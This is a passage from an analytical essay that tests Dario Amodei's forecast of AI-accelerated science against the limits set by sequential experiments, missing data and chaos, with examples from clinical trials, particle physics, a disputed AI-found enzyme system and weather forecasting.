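| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| One patient at a time | 1,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few looks at the results. With T patients, the number of batches needed to come close to √T is about log log T, so squaring the number of patients, from a million to a trillion, adds only one batch.

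Perchet and colleagues reach this regret with a simple rule. In each batch, half the patients get each treatment. If a statistical test then shows that one treatment is better, all later patients get it. If the doctor reaches the last batch without a clear winner, she uses the treatment with the higher average so far. The batches grow rapidly. With three batches and a million patients, she looks at the results after roughly 2,700 patients and again after roughly 139,000. A large difference shows up at the first look, before many people have received the worse treatment. A small difference takes longer to detect, but each patient who gets the worse treatment in the meantime is harmed less.

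Batching can save a lot of time. Perchet and colleagues give the example of a study that measures patients' infections six months after treatment. With their batch sizes, it would take three rounds, or 1.5 years. UCB2, a standard algorithm, could take as many as 56 rounds, or 28 years. UCB2 usually had lower regret in simulations, but with normally distributed results and 10,000 to 40,000 patients, five well-chosen batches had lower regret than UCB2 did with roughly 50.

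Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of treatments. They proved that about log log T batches are necessary as well as sufficient, and that choosing the size of each batch after seeing earlier results hardly helps. They also found that meeting a stricter standard, low regret relative to the actual difference between treatments, takes about log T batches, or around 14 for a million patients. More recent work has found the log log T pattern in harder versions of the problem. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) covers options related by an unknown smooth function, and *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) covers a case where nobody knows beforehand how often the options are nearly tied.

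These results rest on assumptions that suit some parts of science better than others. They assume that each treatment's average effect stays the same, that outcomes are independent of one another, that extreme outcomes are rare, and that a batch can be as large as the doctor likes. The most important assumption is that she starts with a complete list of treatments and has to find the best one on it, so no outcome ever suggests a new treatment.

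### When many rounds stay necessary

Suppose an engineer has a machine with d dials and wants the settings that minimise its error. The error is a convex function of the settings, so it is shaped like a bowl, with no dips other than the lowest one. At each setting she tries, she learns the error and the direction in which it falls fastest. If she uses gradient descent, trying one setting per round and then moving downhill, she gets within ε of the lowest error in about 1/ε² rounds, or about 100 rounds for ε = 0.1.

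Trying many settings at once does not, in general, save her rounds. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, proved that as long as the number of rounds stays below roughly the cube root of d, trying d² or even d³ settings in each round is essentially no better in the worst case than trying one. The mathematician Arkadi Nemirovski had published a similar result in 1994, for a different way of measuring distance. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, raised the limit to roughly the square root of d. With a million dials, that is about 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

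The proofs use a function with N hidden directions, v₁ to v_N. Its value at a point x is the largest of N terms:

f(x) = max over i of (vᵢ · x − iγ)

The product vᵢ · x measures how far x lies along the i-th direction, and γ is a small positive number, so more is subtracted for later directions. To get close to the minimum, the engineer has to find all N directions and move against each of them. But in a space with very many dimensions, a point she picks without knowing a direction will almost certainly lie nearly at right angles to it, so the product is close to zero for every direction she hasn't found. Among these, the next direction in the sequence has the least subtracted, so its term is the largest and hides the others. A million tries in one round can therefore reveal only the next direction.

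Experiments that must be done one after another are like a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next. Extra searchers don't help unless there are enough of them to dig up the whole island at once. In convex optimisation, that would mean making every try in a single round, and Balkanski and Singer cite an earlier proof that the number of tries needed then grows exponentially with the number of variables.

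*Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) gives Nemirovski's limit as a formula. With K tries per round, the number of rounds must be at least of the order of:

(d / ln(2Kd))^(1/3) × ln(1/ε)

K appears only inside a logarithm, so with a million dials, raising the number of tries per round from a thousand to a million lowers this minimum by only about 9%.

Parallel work does help when the engineer needs a very accurate answer. With 10,000 dials and ε = 0.001, and leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the best sequential method takes about 69,000 rounds, while a parallel method by Bubeck and colleagues takes about 2,200. But as in the search for a dose, using fewer rounds requires far more tries. The parallel method needs about 20 trillion in total, while the sequential method needs one per round.

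The limits count only tries, not the thinking between rounds, so even an infinitely intelligent engineer would face the same minimum if she knew nothing else about the machine. Real scientists usually know something about the mechanism they are studying, so the minimum may not apply to them. The limits also describe the worst case, with functions that mathematicians built to be difficult, and problems in nature aren't designed that way. In other respects, the assumptions make the engineer's task easier than real research. Her measurements are exact and the bowl has one bottom, while real experiments are noisy and often have many false bottoms.

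The number of rounds depends heavily on the structure of the problem. Balkanski and Singer contrast their result with the task of choosing a limited set of items when each additional item adds less than the one before, as when placing sensors whose ranges overlap. Until 2018, the best methods for that task needed a number of rounds proportional to the number of items, n, so the task had looked sequential for years. Newer methods need about log n rounds, which showed that most of the earlier rounds were unnecessary.

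### How better thinking removes rounds

Science could contain similar surprises, since researchers rarely know whether the depth of a project comes from nature or from their methods. Suppose a laboratory has a million samples and exactly one is contaminated. Testing half of them together, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, finds it in 20 rounds. But the laboratory can also number the samples in binary, with 20 digits each, and prepare 20 mixtures at once. The first mixture contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The results give the contaminated sample's number, with a 1 for each contaminated mixture and a 0 for each clean one. This takes 20 tests, as before, but only one round. It works only if the test can still detect the contamination among half a million other samples.

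The same trick doesn't work for the chemist's doses, because no experiment lets her measure a single binary digit of the threshold. She can save rounds with prior knowledge instead. If a theory narrows a million doses to a thousand before she starts, she needs ten rounds instead of 20, or three instead of six with nine experiments at a time. If the theory is wrong and the threshold lies outside the thousand, she loses time discovering this and has to widen the search.

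Failed runs add rounds too. If a third of experiments fail and she has to repeat them, the search through a million doses takes 30 rounds on average, or seven and a half years. If careful planning prevents the failures, the search takes five years again. She could also run each experiment twice in parallel. If failures are independent, both copies fail only one time in nine, and the search takes about 22.5 rounds on average. Amodei expects AI to help in a related way, by learning more from a first round so that the second can focus on the key questions.

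None of this removes a round when the next question depends on a result that nobody can predict. If the cell laboratory finds that the treatment fails only when a particular gene is active, its next experiment has to examine that gene. Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by testing every possibility together. For example, they can switch off each of the roughly 20,000 human genes in a single large experiment, because a complete list of genes exists. They still have to wait when the result is something nobody had listed, such as an unknown type of cell, or when the next experiment needs a tool that the last one made possible.

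### A century of biology in ten years, or in one

Amodei's forecast for biology depends on how much of its progress must happen in sequence. He predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years and is even open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but he is "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in one year. He argues that researchers must repeat experiments and hardware designs an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce. A century of progress in a year would require many things to work on the first attempt, including animal experiments and new laboratory facilities.

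The formula for minimum time supports his distinction. Ten years is long enough for about 260 successive two-week cell cultures, 40 three-month experiments or three mouse lifespan studies. One year is long enough for 26 cell cultures or four three-month experiments, but not for a lifespan study. Amodei also suggests that a drug that works very well could take about a year from start to finish, with "a few tries" needed. Three successive tries would then take about three years, which fits within ten years but not within one.

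Whether 100 years of progress can fit into ten also depends on the length of the longest chain of discoveries in which each depends on the one before. Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. At that rate, a century of progress includes about a hundred major discoveries. Suppose each needs at least a year of experiments. If they form ten chains of ten, ten years could be enough, provided that laboratories can work on all the chains at once. If they form a single chain, they will take at least a century, however intelligent the researchers are.

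Amodei thinks many of the discoveries, perhaps most, are independent of one another. Their independence makes a large speed-up more plausible, but weakens part of his case against the one-year forecast. If 90 of the hundred were independent and each took a year, most of the century's discoveries would be finished after the first year. His stronger reason is that each discovery needs several attempts. Five rounds of three months take 15 months, even for a discovery that depends on no other.

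Amodei's openness to 1,000 years of progress in ten is harder to reconcile with the rest of his view, because it implies the same average rate as 100 years in one. If chains of discoveries grow in proportion to progress, anyone who could make 1,000 years of progress in ten could also make 100 in one. The two views are compatible only if there is a large delay at the start, for instance to build laboratories, or if most of the additional progress happens in parallel and adds little to the longest chain. Amodei mentions an unavoidable constant delay but doesn't estimate its length.

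He also doesn't measure how the discoveries depend on one another. He argues that talent limits their rate more than lengthy experiments do, since the same few people often make several of them and many could have been made years earlier. For example, he notes that biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. These observations are reasonable evidence that cleverer researchers would have been faster. But successful scientists also get more money and better laboratories, which could explain some of their repeated success. And part of the 25 years went into experiments that established what CRISPR does in bacteria, so although the example shows that some of the delay was avoidable, it doesn't show how much.

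Amodei includes a doubled human lifespan among the possible results, which is a severe test of the argument. He concedes in a footnote that it "may be hard to know" within the 5 to 10 years whether lifespan has doubled. If doctors gave a treatment to 75-year-olds in the fifth year, the survivors would be 80 in the tenth and would not reach 150 for another 70 years.

Researchers could learn sooner whether a drug reduces deaths in old age. Roughly one in twenty 80-year-olds dies each year in rich countries. In a trial with 5,000 80-year-olds on the treatment and 5,000 without it, a drug that halved this risk would prevent about 125 deaths in the first year, far too many to be due to chance. The trial would show that the drug saves lives at 80, but not that the benefit lasts to 150. A treatment could therefore be working as Amodei hopes decades before there was evidence that it doubles lifespan.

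Amodei's answer is to find reliable biomarkers of ageing, which are measurements, for example in blood, that show within months how fast a person is ageing. They would make each round of experiments much shorter. Researchers could check candidate markers quickly using blood samples stored decades ago, because they already know how long many of the donors lived. But a marker that predicts death in untreated people may stop doing so once a drug changes it. The drug might improve the marker without slowing ageing, just as lowering a fever doesn't necessarily cure the infection. To rule this out, researchers have to give people the drug and wait to see how long they live.

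## Missing data: the case of particle physics

Researchers who study ageing can get the data they lack by waiting, but particle physicists often can't, because no existing machine produces the collisions they need. Amodei, who uses particle physicists as his example of missing data, says they are very ingenious and have developed a wide range of theories, but have too little accelerator data to tell which is right.

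The Standard Model, particle physicists' best-tested theory, describes the known particles and every known force except gravity. It doesn't explain dark matter, or why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. Theorists have proposed many extensions that might explain these, and most of them add new particles. In 2012, experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which protons collide, found the Higgs boson, the last missing particle of the Standard Model. Experiments there have found no particle beyond the Standard Model since.

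### Theories with the same predictions

A physicist who compares theories A and B can update her odds with Bayes' rule:

odds after the data = odds before × (probability of the data under A / probability of the data under B)

If two theories assign the same probability to every result a physicist's collider can produce, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and the data can't change the odds between them. A cleverer physicist would calculate the same ratio. She could still change the odds before seeing the data, for instance by proving that one theory contradicts itself, but once she has ruled out the inconsistent theories, she can't choose among the rest by thinking.

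Rival theories usually differ slightly even at energies the collider can reach. Suppose theory A adds a particle too heavy for the collider to make. The particle still affects collisions between lighter particles, typically by a fraction of about (E/M)², where E is the collision energy and M is the heavy particle's mass expressed as energy. At E = 1 tera-electronvolt (TeV), a 10 TeV particle changes the collision rate by about 1%. Counting N collisions gives the rate with an expected fractional error of 1/√N, so after 250,000 collisions a 1% change is five times the expected error.

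A particle of 100 TeV changes the rate by only 0.01%, and the same certainty takes 2.5 billion collisions. A particle ten times heavier therefore requires ten thousand times as much data. Long before then, other errors would swamp the effect, such as uncertainty about the beams' intensity. If the physicist instead raised the collision energy to 10 TeV, the change would be 1% again. The gain is smaller in practice because high-energy collisions are rarer, but it is why physicists ask for bigger machines as well as longer runs.

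### The 750 GeV excess

On 15 December 2015, the LHC's two general-purpose experiments, ATLAS and CMS, reported more photon pairs than expected at combined energies near 750 GeV. A new particle about six times as heavy as the Higgs boson could have produced this excess by decaying into two photons.

Physicists state the strength of an excess in standard deviations (σ). The ATLAS bump was about 3.5σ, which chance alone would produce at a given energy roughly once in 4,300 tries. Physicists conventionally require 5σ to claim a discovery, or once in 3.5 million tries. But ATLAS had searched many energies, and a bump at any of them would have drawn attention. Allowing for this reduced the significance to about 2σ. CMS had a weaker bump at a similar energy, which encouraged people to take both seriously.

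Theorists responded with a flood of papers, a habit that particle physicists call ambulance chasing. In *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, Backović (2016) assumed that the number of new papers per day falls in inverse proportion to the time since the announcement, so the total grows logarithmically. From the first 50 days, he predicted about 271 papers by 1 June 2016 and 304 by 1 September, but the total reached about 500.

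In August 2016, ATLAS and CMS presented roughly four times as much new data, and the bump had disappeared. A real particle would have shown up at about 7σ in the new data alone, because significance grows with the square root of the amount of data.

Hundreds of different models could explain the bump, since it consisted of only a dozen or so surplus events in ATLAS and fewer in CMS. Other papers, such as *Re-examining the significance of the 750 GeV diphoton excess at ATLAS* (2016), went back to the statistics, but they used the same few photons. A superintelligent physicist in January 2016 couldn't have known whether the particle existed. She could have put the odds low, given how many earlier bumps had faded, and saved the effort that went into several hundred papers.

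Careful thought can resolve some anomalies. Backović lists eight earlier surges of this kind since 2007, and experimenters had refuted at least three of the results behind them by the time he wrote. One was the OPERA experiment's 2011 report that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. About 190 days after the announcement, the team revealed an error in its own equipment, which a sharper team might have found in a week. Another was the BICEP2 team's claim in 2014 to have seen traces of gravitational waves from the early universe. About 320 days later, a joint analysis with the Planck satellite team showed that dust in our galaxy accounted for much of the signal, which nobody could have established without measuring the dust.

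### How far better analysis goes

Suppose a search collects 10,000 ordinary background collisions and 200 from a new process. The background fluctuates by about √10,000 = 100, so the excess of 200 is a 2σ signal. With four times the data, the excess is 800 and the fluctuation is 200, which gives 4σ.

An analyst can also increase significance without new data. Suppose she finds a property that splits the collisions into two groups, one with 160 signal and 2,000 background events, the other with 40 and 8,000. The first group has a significance of 160/√2,000 = 3.58σ and the second 0.45σ. The squares add, so the combined significance is 3.6σ, up from 2σ without the split. Because significance grows with the square root of running time, the same gain from data alone would require running the collider about (3.6/2)² ≈ 3.25 times as long.

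Projections for Higgs pairs show a gain of about this size. Physicists want to observe collisions that produce two Higgs bosons at once, because the rate of these collisions depends on how strongly the Higgs boson interacts with itself, which nobody has measured well. Such collisions are so rare that physicists expect to need the High-Luminosity LHC (HL-LHC), an upgrade that will produce far more collisions overall. In 2019, they expected ATLAS and CMS together to reach a significance of about 4σ by the end of the HL-LHC's life. *Highlights of the HL-LHC physics projections by ATLAS and CMS* (ATLAS and CMS Collaborations, 2025) now reports an expected significance of more than 7σ from the same amount of data, and more than 5σ from two-thirds of it. Going from 4σ to 7σ would otherwise have taken (7/4)² ≈ 3.1 times the data.

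Much of the improvement comes from neural networks that better identify which kind of particle started a jet, the narrow spray of particles that a quark leaves in the detector. Some comes from the newer projection covering additional ways for the two Higgs bosons to decay, and from its assumption of a further 5% gain in identifying certain particles, which the collaborations expected from data they were then collecting. Both figures are forecasts, so the factor of three measures how much physicists' expectations have changed. The 2025 forecast may be too low, since the collaborations say that analysis has usually improved faster than they projected.

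A more powerful machine could also increase statistical significance. *Report on the Physics at the HL-LHC and Perspectives for the HE-LHC* (2019) considers a version of the LHC with new magnets and nearly twice the collision energy. With five times the HL-LHC's data, one detector would reach 5.4σ for Higgs pairs in a single type of decay, if errors not due to chance stayed the same. If analysts halved those errors, it would reach 5.9σ.

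In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson found a limit to what better analysis can achieve. Suppose an analyst must decide between two fully specified theories. For each collision, she divides its probability under the first theory by its probability under the second, then multiplies all the ratios together. She accepts the first theory if the product exceeds some threshold. Neyman and Pearson proved that no other test with the same rate of false alarms detects a real effect more often.

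In the earlier example, if the property that splits the collisions into two groups captures everything the detector recorded about the difference between signal and background, then no analysis can do better than 3.6σ. Two collisions that look the same to the detector have the same ratio, whatever produced them. A neural network that learns to tell signal from background in effect learns to approximate the ratio, so later networks have less and less left to gain. Nobody knows exactly how close today's analyses are to the limit, because physicists can't calculate the ratio exactly. It depends on every hidden way a collision could have produced the same debris.

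The theorem doesn't cover which theories to test. If a physicist doesn't know what kind of signal to look for, no single test is best, and good judgement about where to look could matter a great deal. The theorem also applies only to the data that were recorded, and the LHC records only a tiny fraction of its collisions. A fast filter called the trigger discards the rest within moments. In the run that ended in 2018, CMS's trigger limited the search for one type of Higgs-pair decay, and the collaboration has since installed a better trigger. Better-designed triggers can save more of the right collisions in future, but physicists can't recover the ones that earlier triggers discarded.

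Amodei's example also leaves out a problem in particle physics that more thinking could help solve. To learn how strongly the Higgs boson interacts with other particles, physicists compare measured rates with calculated ones, and the calculations are approximate. The ATLAS and CMS Collaborations expect theoretical errors to dominate for most of these interactions at the HL-LHC, even assuming that theorists halve many of those errors. If the statistical error is 1% and the theoretical error is 2%, the total is √(1² + 2²) = 2.24%. Quadrupling the data lowers the total to 2.06%, while halving the theoretical error, which superintelligent theorists could do without new collisions, lowers it to 1.41%.

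### Building the next collider

The LHC shut down in mid-2026 so that engineers could install the upgrade. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, plans to restart it in 2030 and operate it until about 2041. CERN has budgeted roughly a billion Swiss francs for the accelerator's materials, not counting staff or the detectors. Its member states approved the project in 2016, so even an upgrade in an existing tunnel will have taken fourteen years from approval to first collisions.

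CERN's proposed successor to the LHC, the Future Circular Collider, would need a new tunnel 91 kilometres long. In its 2025 feasibility study, CERN estimated that the first stage would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs. The member states expect to decide around 2028 whether to build it. Construction could begin in the early 2030s, with first collisions in the second half of the 2040s. The first stage would collide electrons with positrons at lower energies than the LHC's to measure known particles very precisely. A proton collider with several times the LHC's energy, which could produce much heavier particles directly, would follow in the same tunnel in the 2070s, about half a century from now.

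Designing the machine, simulating its beams and preparing environmental studies consist mostly of thinking, so a country of geniuses might finish them in months. The geniuses could save much less time in getting some two dozen governments to pay for the machine, though a cheaper design would help.

If a boring machine advances 15 metres a day, eight machines would need about two years to dig a 91-kilometre tunnel, and crews must also dig shafts and caverns before anyone can install equipment. The proton collider needs thousands of magnets stronger than any that industry now makes in bulk, and physicists have to wind, cool and test prototypes in sequence. Greater intelligence would probably save the most time here, because a better superconductor or magnet design could bring the collider forward by decades.

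The last step is collecting the data. If the HL-LHC gathers its data evenly over ten years and ends with 7σ for Higgs pairs, it will have only 7/√10 ≈ 2.2σ after the first year. Better control of the beams could raise the collision rate, but only as far as the detectors can tolerate.

As a rough illustration, suppose the first stage of the new collider is 20 years away, with seven years of preparation and thirteen of construction. If AI cut the preparation to one year and the construction by a third, collisions would begin in just under ten years. Even with that large gain, physicists would wait for the collider's first data through nearly all of the decade in which Amodei expects a century of progress in biology.

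### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky has argued for almost the opposite view of data. In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, humanity receives a transmission from another universe at one bit per second. After five hours, people notice that the message approximately repeats every 16,384 bits, and that neighbouring groups of 32 bits resemble each other. They conclude that they are looking at the rows of a picture. They begin to work out the physics of the other universe from small irregularities in how the groups vary. The senders turn out to be slower and less intelligent than the humans, who eventually outwit them.

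The humans represent an AI, and the senders represent us. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists, but still very inefficiently compared with what is possible. He says a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a reply by a computational physicist, calls the passage wrong or at least misleading.

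At 30 frames a second, an apple released in the first frame has fallen about 2.2 centimetres by the third. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity and Newton's theory differ by less than one part in a billion. Over 2.2 centimetres, that is about a tenth of the width of an atom, and tens of millions of times smaller than a webcam's pixel. Three frames may not even be enough to check that the apple's acceleration is constant. Some parabola passes through any three positions at three different times, so an observer who doesn't know the apple's initial speed needs a fourth frame.

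Three ordinary webcam frames contain tens of millions of bits, and a few thousand are enough to write down Einstein's equations. But nearly all of the bits in the frames describe the colour of the apple and the light in the room, which would be the same under either theory. An observation helps us choose between rival theories only to the extent that they predict it differently, which is what the fraction in Bayes' rule measures.

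Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would have general relativity as a hypothesis. He may be right, since a mind that lists simple mathematical laws could well include it. But the mind would also list many other laws that fit the apple equally well and, like particle physicists today, would have no way to choose among them. *That Alien Message The Animation*, an adaptation that Arthur Frost wrote and Yudkowsky reviewed, concedes in passing that theorists often do their work and then wait years for an accelerator big enough to check it.

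The history of general relativity supports Yudkowsky better than the apple does. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns faster than Newton's theory predicts, by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century. When Einstein completed his theory in 1915, it gave this figure without any adjustment. A better mind might have used the evidence decades earlier, though it would also have had to invent some of the physics and mathematics that Einstein inherited. Only new data convinced most physicists. During the eclipse of 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the Sun and found that its gravity bent their light by about twice as much as a simple Newtonian calculation gives.

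### Results that nobody has used

How much a superintelligence could learn without new experiments therefore depends on how many cases like Mercury's orbit existing records contain. Some physicists think there are many. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that human cognition increasingly limits science, because researchers can't process all the information they have or explore more than a small part of the possible theories. They add that even where experiments limit the rate of progress, AI could improve the next experiment by comparing earlier results with new hypotheses on a scale that no individual can manage.

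Their main demonstration is weaker than their argument. Denario, a system of cooperating AI agents that some of them built, identified hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of a mathematical defect. This helps rule out bad theories but doesn't show which of the remaining ones is true. In a field that already has too many theories, a system that generates more could make the shortage of data worse.

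The evidence from chemistry is better. *Scaling Science* (Ding 2026) describes how Kozlov and colleagues used machine learning to search about 22,000 old mass spectrometry records (measurements of the masses of molecules in a sample) for reactions that the original chemists had missed. Further experiments confirmed some of what they found. In another case, a model trained on a laboratory's past attempts at making crystals, including the failures, recommended conditions that worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by human experts.

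Failures like these rarely reach a journal, because researchers tend to publish results that support their hypotheses and leave the rest in notebooks. Even the results they publish may take years to appear. Ding calls this the scientific memory wall. He wants laboratories to record every experiment in machine-readable form and share it immediately, so that AI has more data to work with. This would help most in fields where thousands of laboratories run small, varied experiments and lose most of the results. In particle physics, a few large collaborations already store their data centrally and analyze it for years, so fewer surprises are likely to remain.

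### Biology and the enzyme dispute

Amodei says that biology lacks data quality more than quantity, because researchers rarely get a clear measurement of one effect among the thousands of other processes in a cell. He used to measure proteins in biological samples, and he recalls that even very large datasets left out the type of cell a protein came from, its location in the cell, and the cell's stage of life. Later analysis can't recover these details if nobody recorded them. Similarly, Ding says that large databases hold many antibody sequences but often don't record what each antibody binds to or how tightly. Structure-prediction programs such as AlphaFold also struggle with the flexible loops that do the binding, partly because laboratories have measured too few of them.

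A discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026 illustrates how much a search of existing biological data can yield, and where it stops. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues set copies of the company's AI model, Claude, to search public databases of DNA, mostly from microbes and viruses. These databases double in size about every four years. Attention was the scarce input, because ordinary search programs find only the features they are told to look for, and experts can't read billions of sequences by eye.

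The agents were looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed that in some large viruses that infect bacteria, a reverse transcriptase gene sat beside a row of repeated DNA sequences and the gene for an unknown protein. The pattern resembles the bacterial DNA behind the gene-editing technique CRISPR. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, biologists already knew of the enzyme itself, and Anthropic claimed only the surrounding system as new. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude worked "with only high-level direction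 from our scientists".

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, details his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a 2023 patent filing that names him as a co-inventor covers them. His group had identified the repeats more than a year before the announcement, partly by analysing the same public 2022 dataset that Claude later used. None of this had appeared in a journal, but the group had used Claude for three years to write code and draft papers. In the process, they had given it key findings, including in drafts of Mestre's dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes.

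Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre told CNN that he can't prove the company took his work (the report appears in Scripps News as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He now thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes to start from but did not publish their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

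The dispute matters for any estimate of how much AI speeds up science. Comparing 21 hours of searching with Mestre's four years would be misleading, because his group spent those years on far more than finding the pattern, and nobody outside Anthropic can yet say how much the agents found unaided. Anthropic says that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for the same search.

On either account, the pattern was in public databases, so finding it took no new experiment. If Anthropic's account is right, its team also spent effort rediscovering something another group had known for at least a year and not published, which is the kind of waste Ding complains about.

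More thought about the sequences won't be enough to show what the system does. Anthropic says the system's function is unknown, although early laboratory tests hint that it might be programmable, as CRISPR is. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but said they don't demonstrate gene editing. Human scientists do all of Anthropic's laboratory work, and their next step, testing the molecules, is slow.

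The quarrel could also make data scarcer. Mestre says he is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other models. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to give an AI company's tools unpublished results, which no model can get from a public database.

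## Chaos and physical law

Particle physicists can't tell which of their theories is right, whereas weather forecasters have had the equations for moving air since the nineteenth century. Forecasters also collect millions of measurements a day, yet they can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next month. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in today's measurements grow until they ruin the forecast.

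Chaos limits what people can predict, but they may still be able to control a system they can't predict. Physical laws limit what people can do. For example, nobody can get a signal to Mars faster than light.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster's measurement of the starting state is off by a small amount δ. In a chaotic system, the error grows exponentially on average while it is still small, so after time t it is:

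error = δ × e^(λt)

The rate of growth, λ, is the Lyapunov exponent, which takes its name from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Let Δ be the largest error at which the forecast is still useful. The prediction horizon, T, is the time the error takes to reach Δ, so δ × e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing both sides by δ and taking logarithms gives:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely then adds ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days, to the horizon, because 1,000 is roughly ten doublings and each takes two days. The next 20 days require another factor of 1,000, so adding 40 days requires a million times the original precision.

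More computing power can reduce the errors that the calculation adds, but Amodei notes that measurement error may limit even this small gain. If the instruments are wrong in the third digit, a computer that works to twenty digits only calculates the consequences of the wrong starting state more precisely. Better thinking can reduce δ, for example through better instruments or cleverer ways of combining their readings, but it can't change λ, which is a property of the atmosphere.

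### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

The formula sets no upper limit on T, so a forecaster who keeps improving her measurements can always predict further ahead. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there may be a limit for the atmosphere. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to storm systems thousands of kilometres across, and the small ones change faster. An error in the smallest eddies soon causes errors in eddies twice as large, then in those twice as large again, until it affects the storm systems.

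The physicist Tim Palmer explains in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* why this climb can take a finite time however small the first error is. In three-dimensional turbulence, each halving of the eddies' size shortens the time an error needs to reach the next size up by a factor of about 0.63. If the last step, to the largest weather systems, takes five days (an illustrative figure), an error that starts in infinitely small eddies needs:

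5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

If forecasters could measure everything perfectly down to a thousandth of the size of the largest weather systems (about ten halvings), perfect knowledge of everything smaller would extend the forecast by only about three hours.

Palmer notes that the argument fails for two-dimensional flow and for some of the simplified equations meteorologists use for large-scale weather. The largest weather systems are so wide and shallow that they behave partly like two-dimensional flow, so it is still unclear whether the real atmosphere has such a limit.

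*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week figure to a different source, a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model left out important atmospheric processes. More realistic models have raised the limit only modestly. In one, cutting today's starting error tenfold extended useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Others, with nearly perfect starting data, gave about 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics.

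### What AI weather models have changed

Forecasters traditionally solve the equations of air flow on supercomputers. AI weather models instead learn from decades of records how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. *GraphCast* (2022), from Google DeepMind, presented a model that produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute and beat the best conventional single forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

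The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run its own AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system since February 2025. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the AI model is more accurate for the vast majority of variables and forecast lengths.

AI compares less well with physics-based forecasting on ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that start from slightly different states to show how uncertain the outcome is. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reports that AIFS runs ten times faster than the physics-based system on about a thousandth of the energy, but that the physics-based ensemble was substantially better at every range studied. Statistical corrections to both ensembles removed much of the difference, and newer models may have closed the rest. In its developers' own test in July and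 August 2026, *WeatherNext 3* (2026) beat the AIFS ensemble by roughly 10% on upper-air variables in the first week. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that AI also has an advantage in forecasting record-breaking heat, which should be hard for models that learn from the past.

All of these gains fall within the usual two-week limit. The atmospheric scientists Vonich and Hakim challenged that limit. They ran GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with the actual weather. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce it, and ran the forecast again. After up to 100 rounds, they lengthened the forecast by three days and continued adjusting.

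The adjusted starting states reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average, although the adjustments were only about as large as ordinary errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. Vonich and Hakim fitted forecasts of up to 32 days for 61 of the starting times. By a common standard, these forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

Nobody can forecast a month ahead this way, because finding the right starting state requires knowing the next month's weather. Vonich and Hakim also averaged their adjustments into a correction that a forecaster could apply in advance, but it reduced the error by only 1 to 2%.

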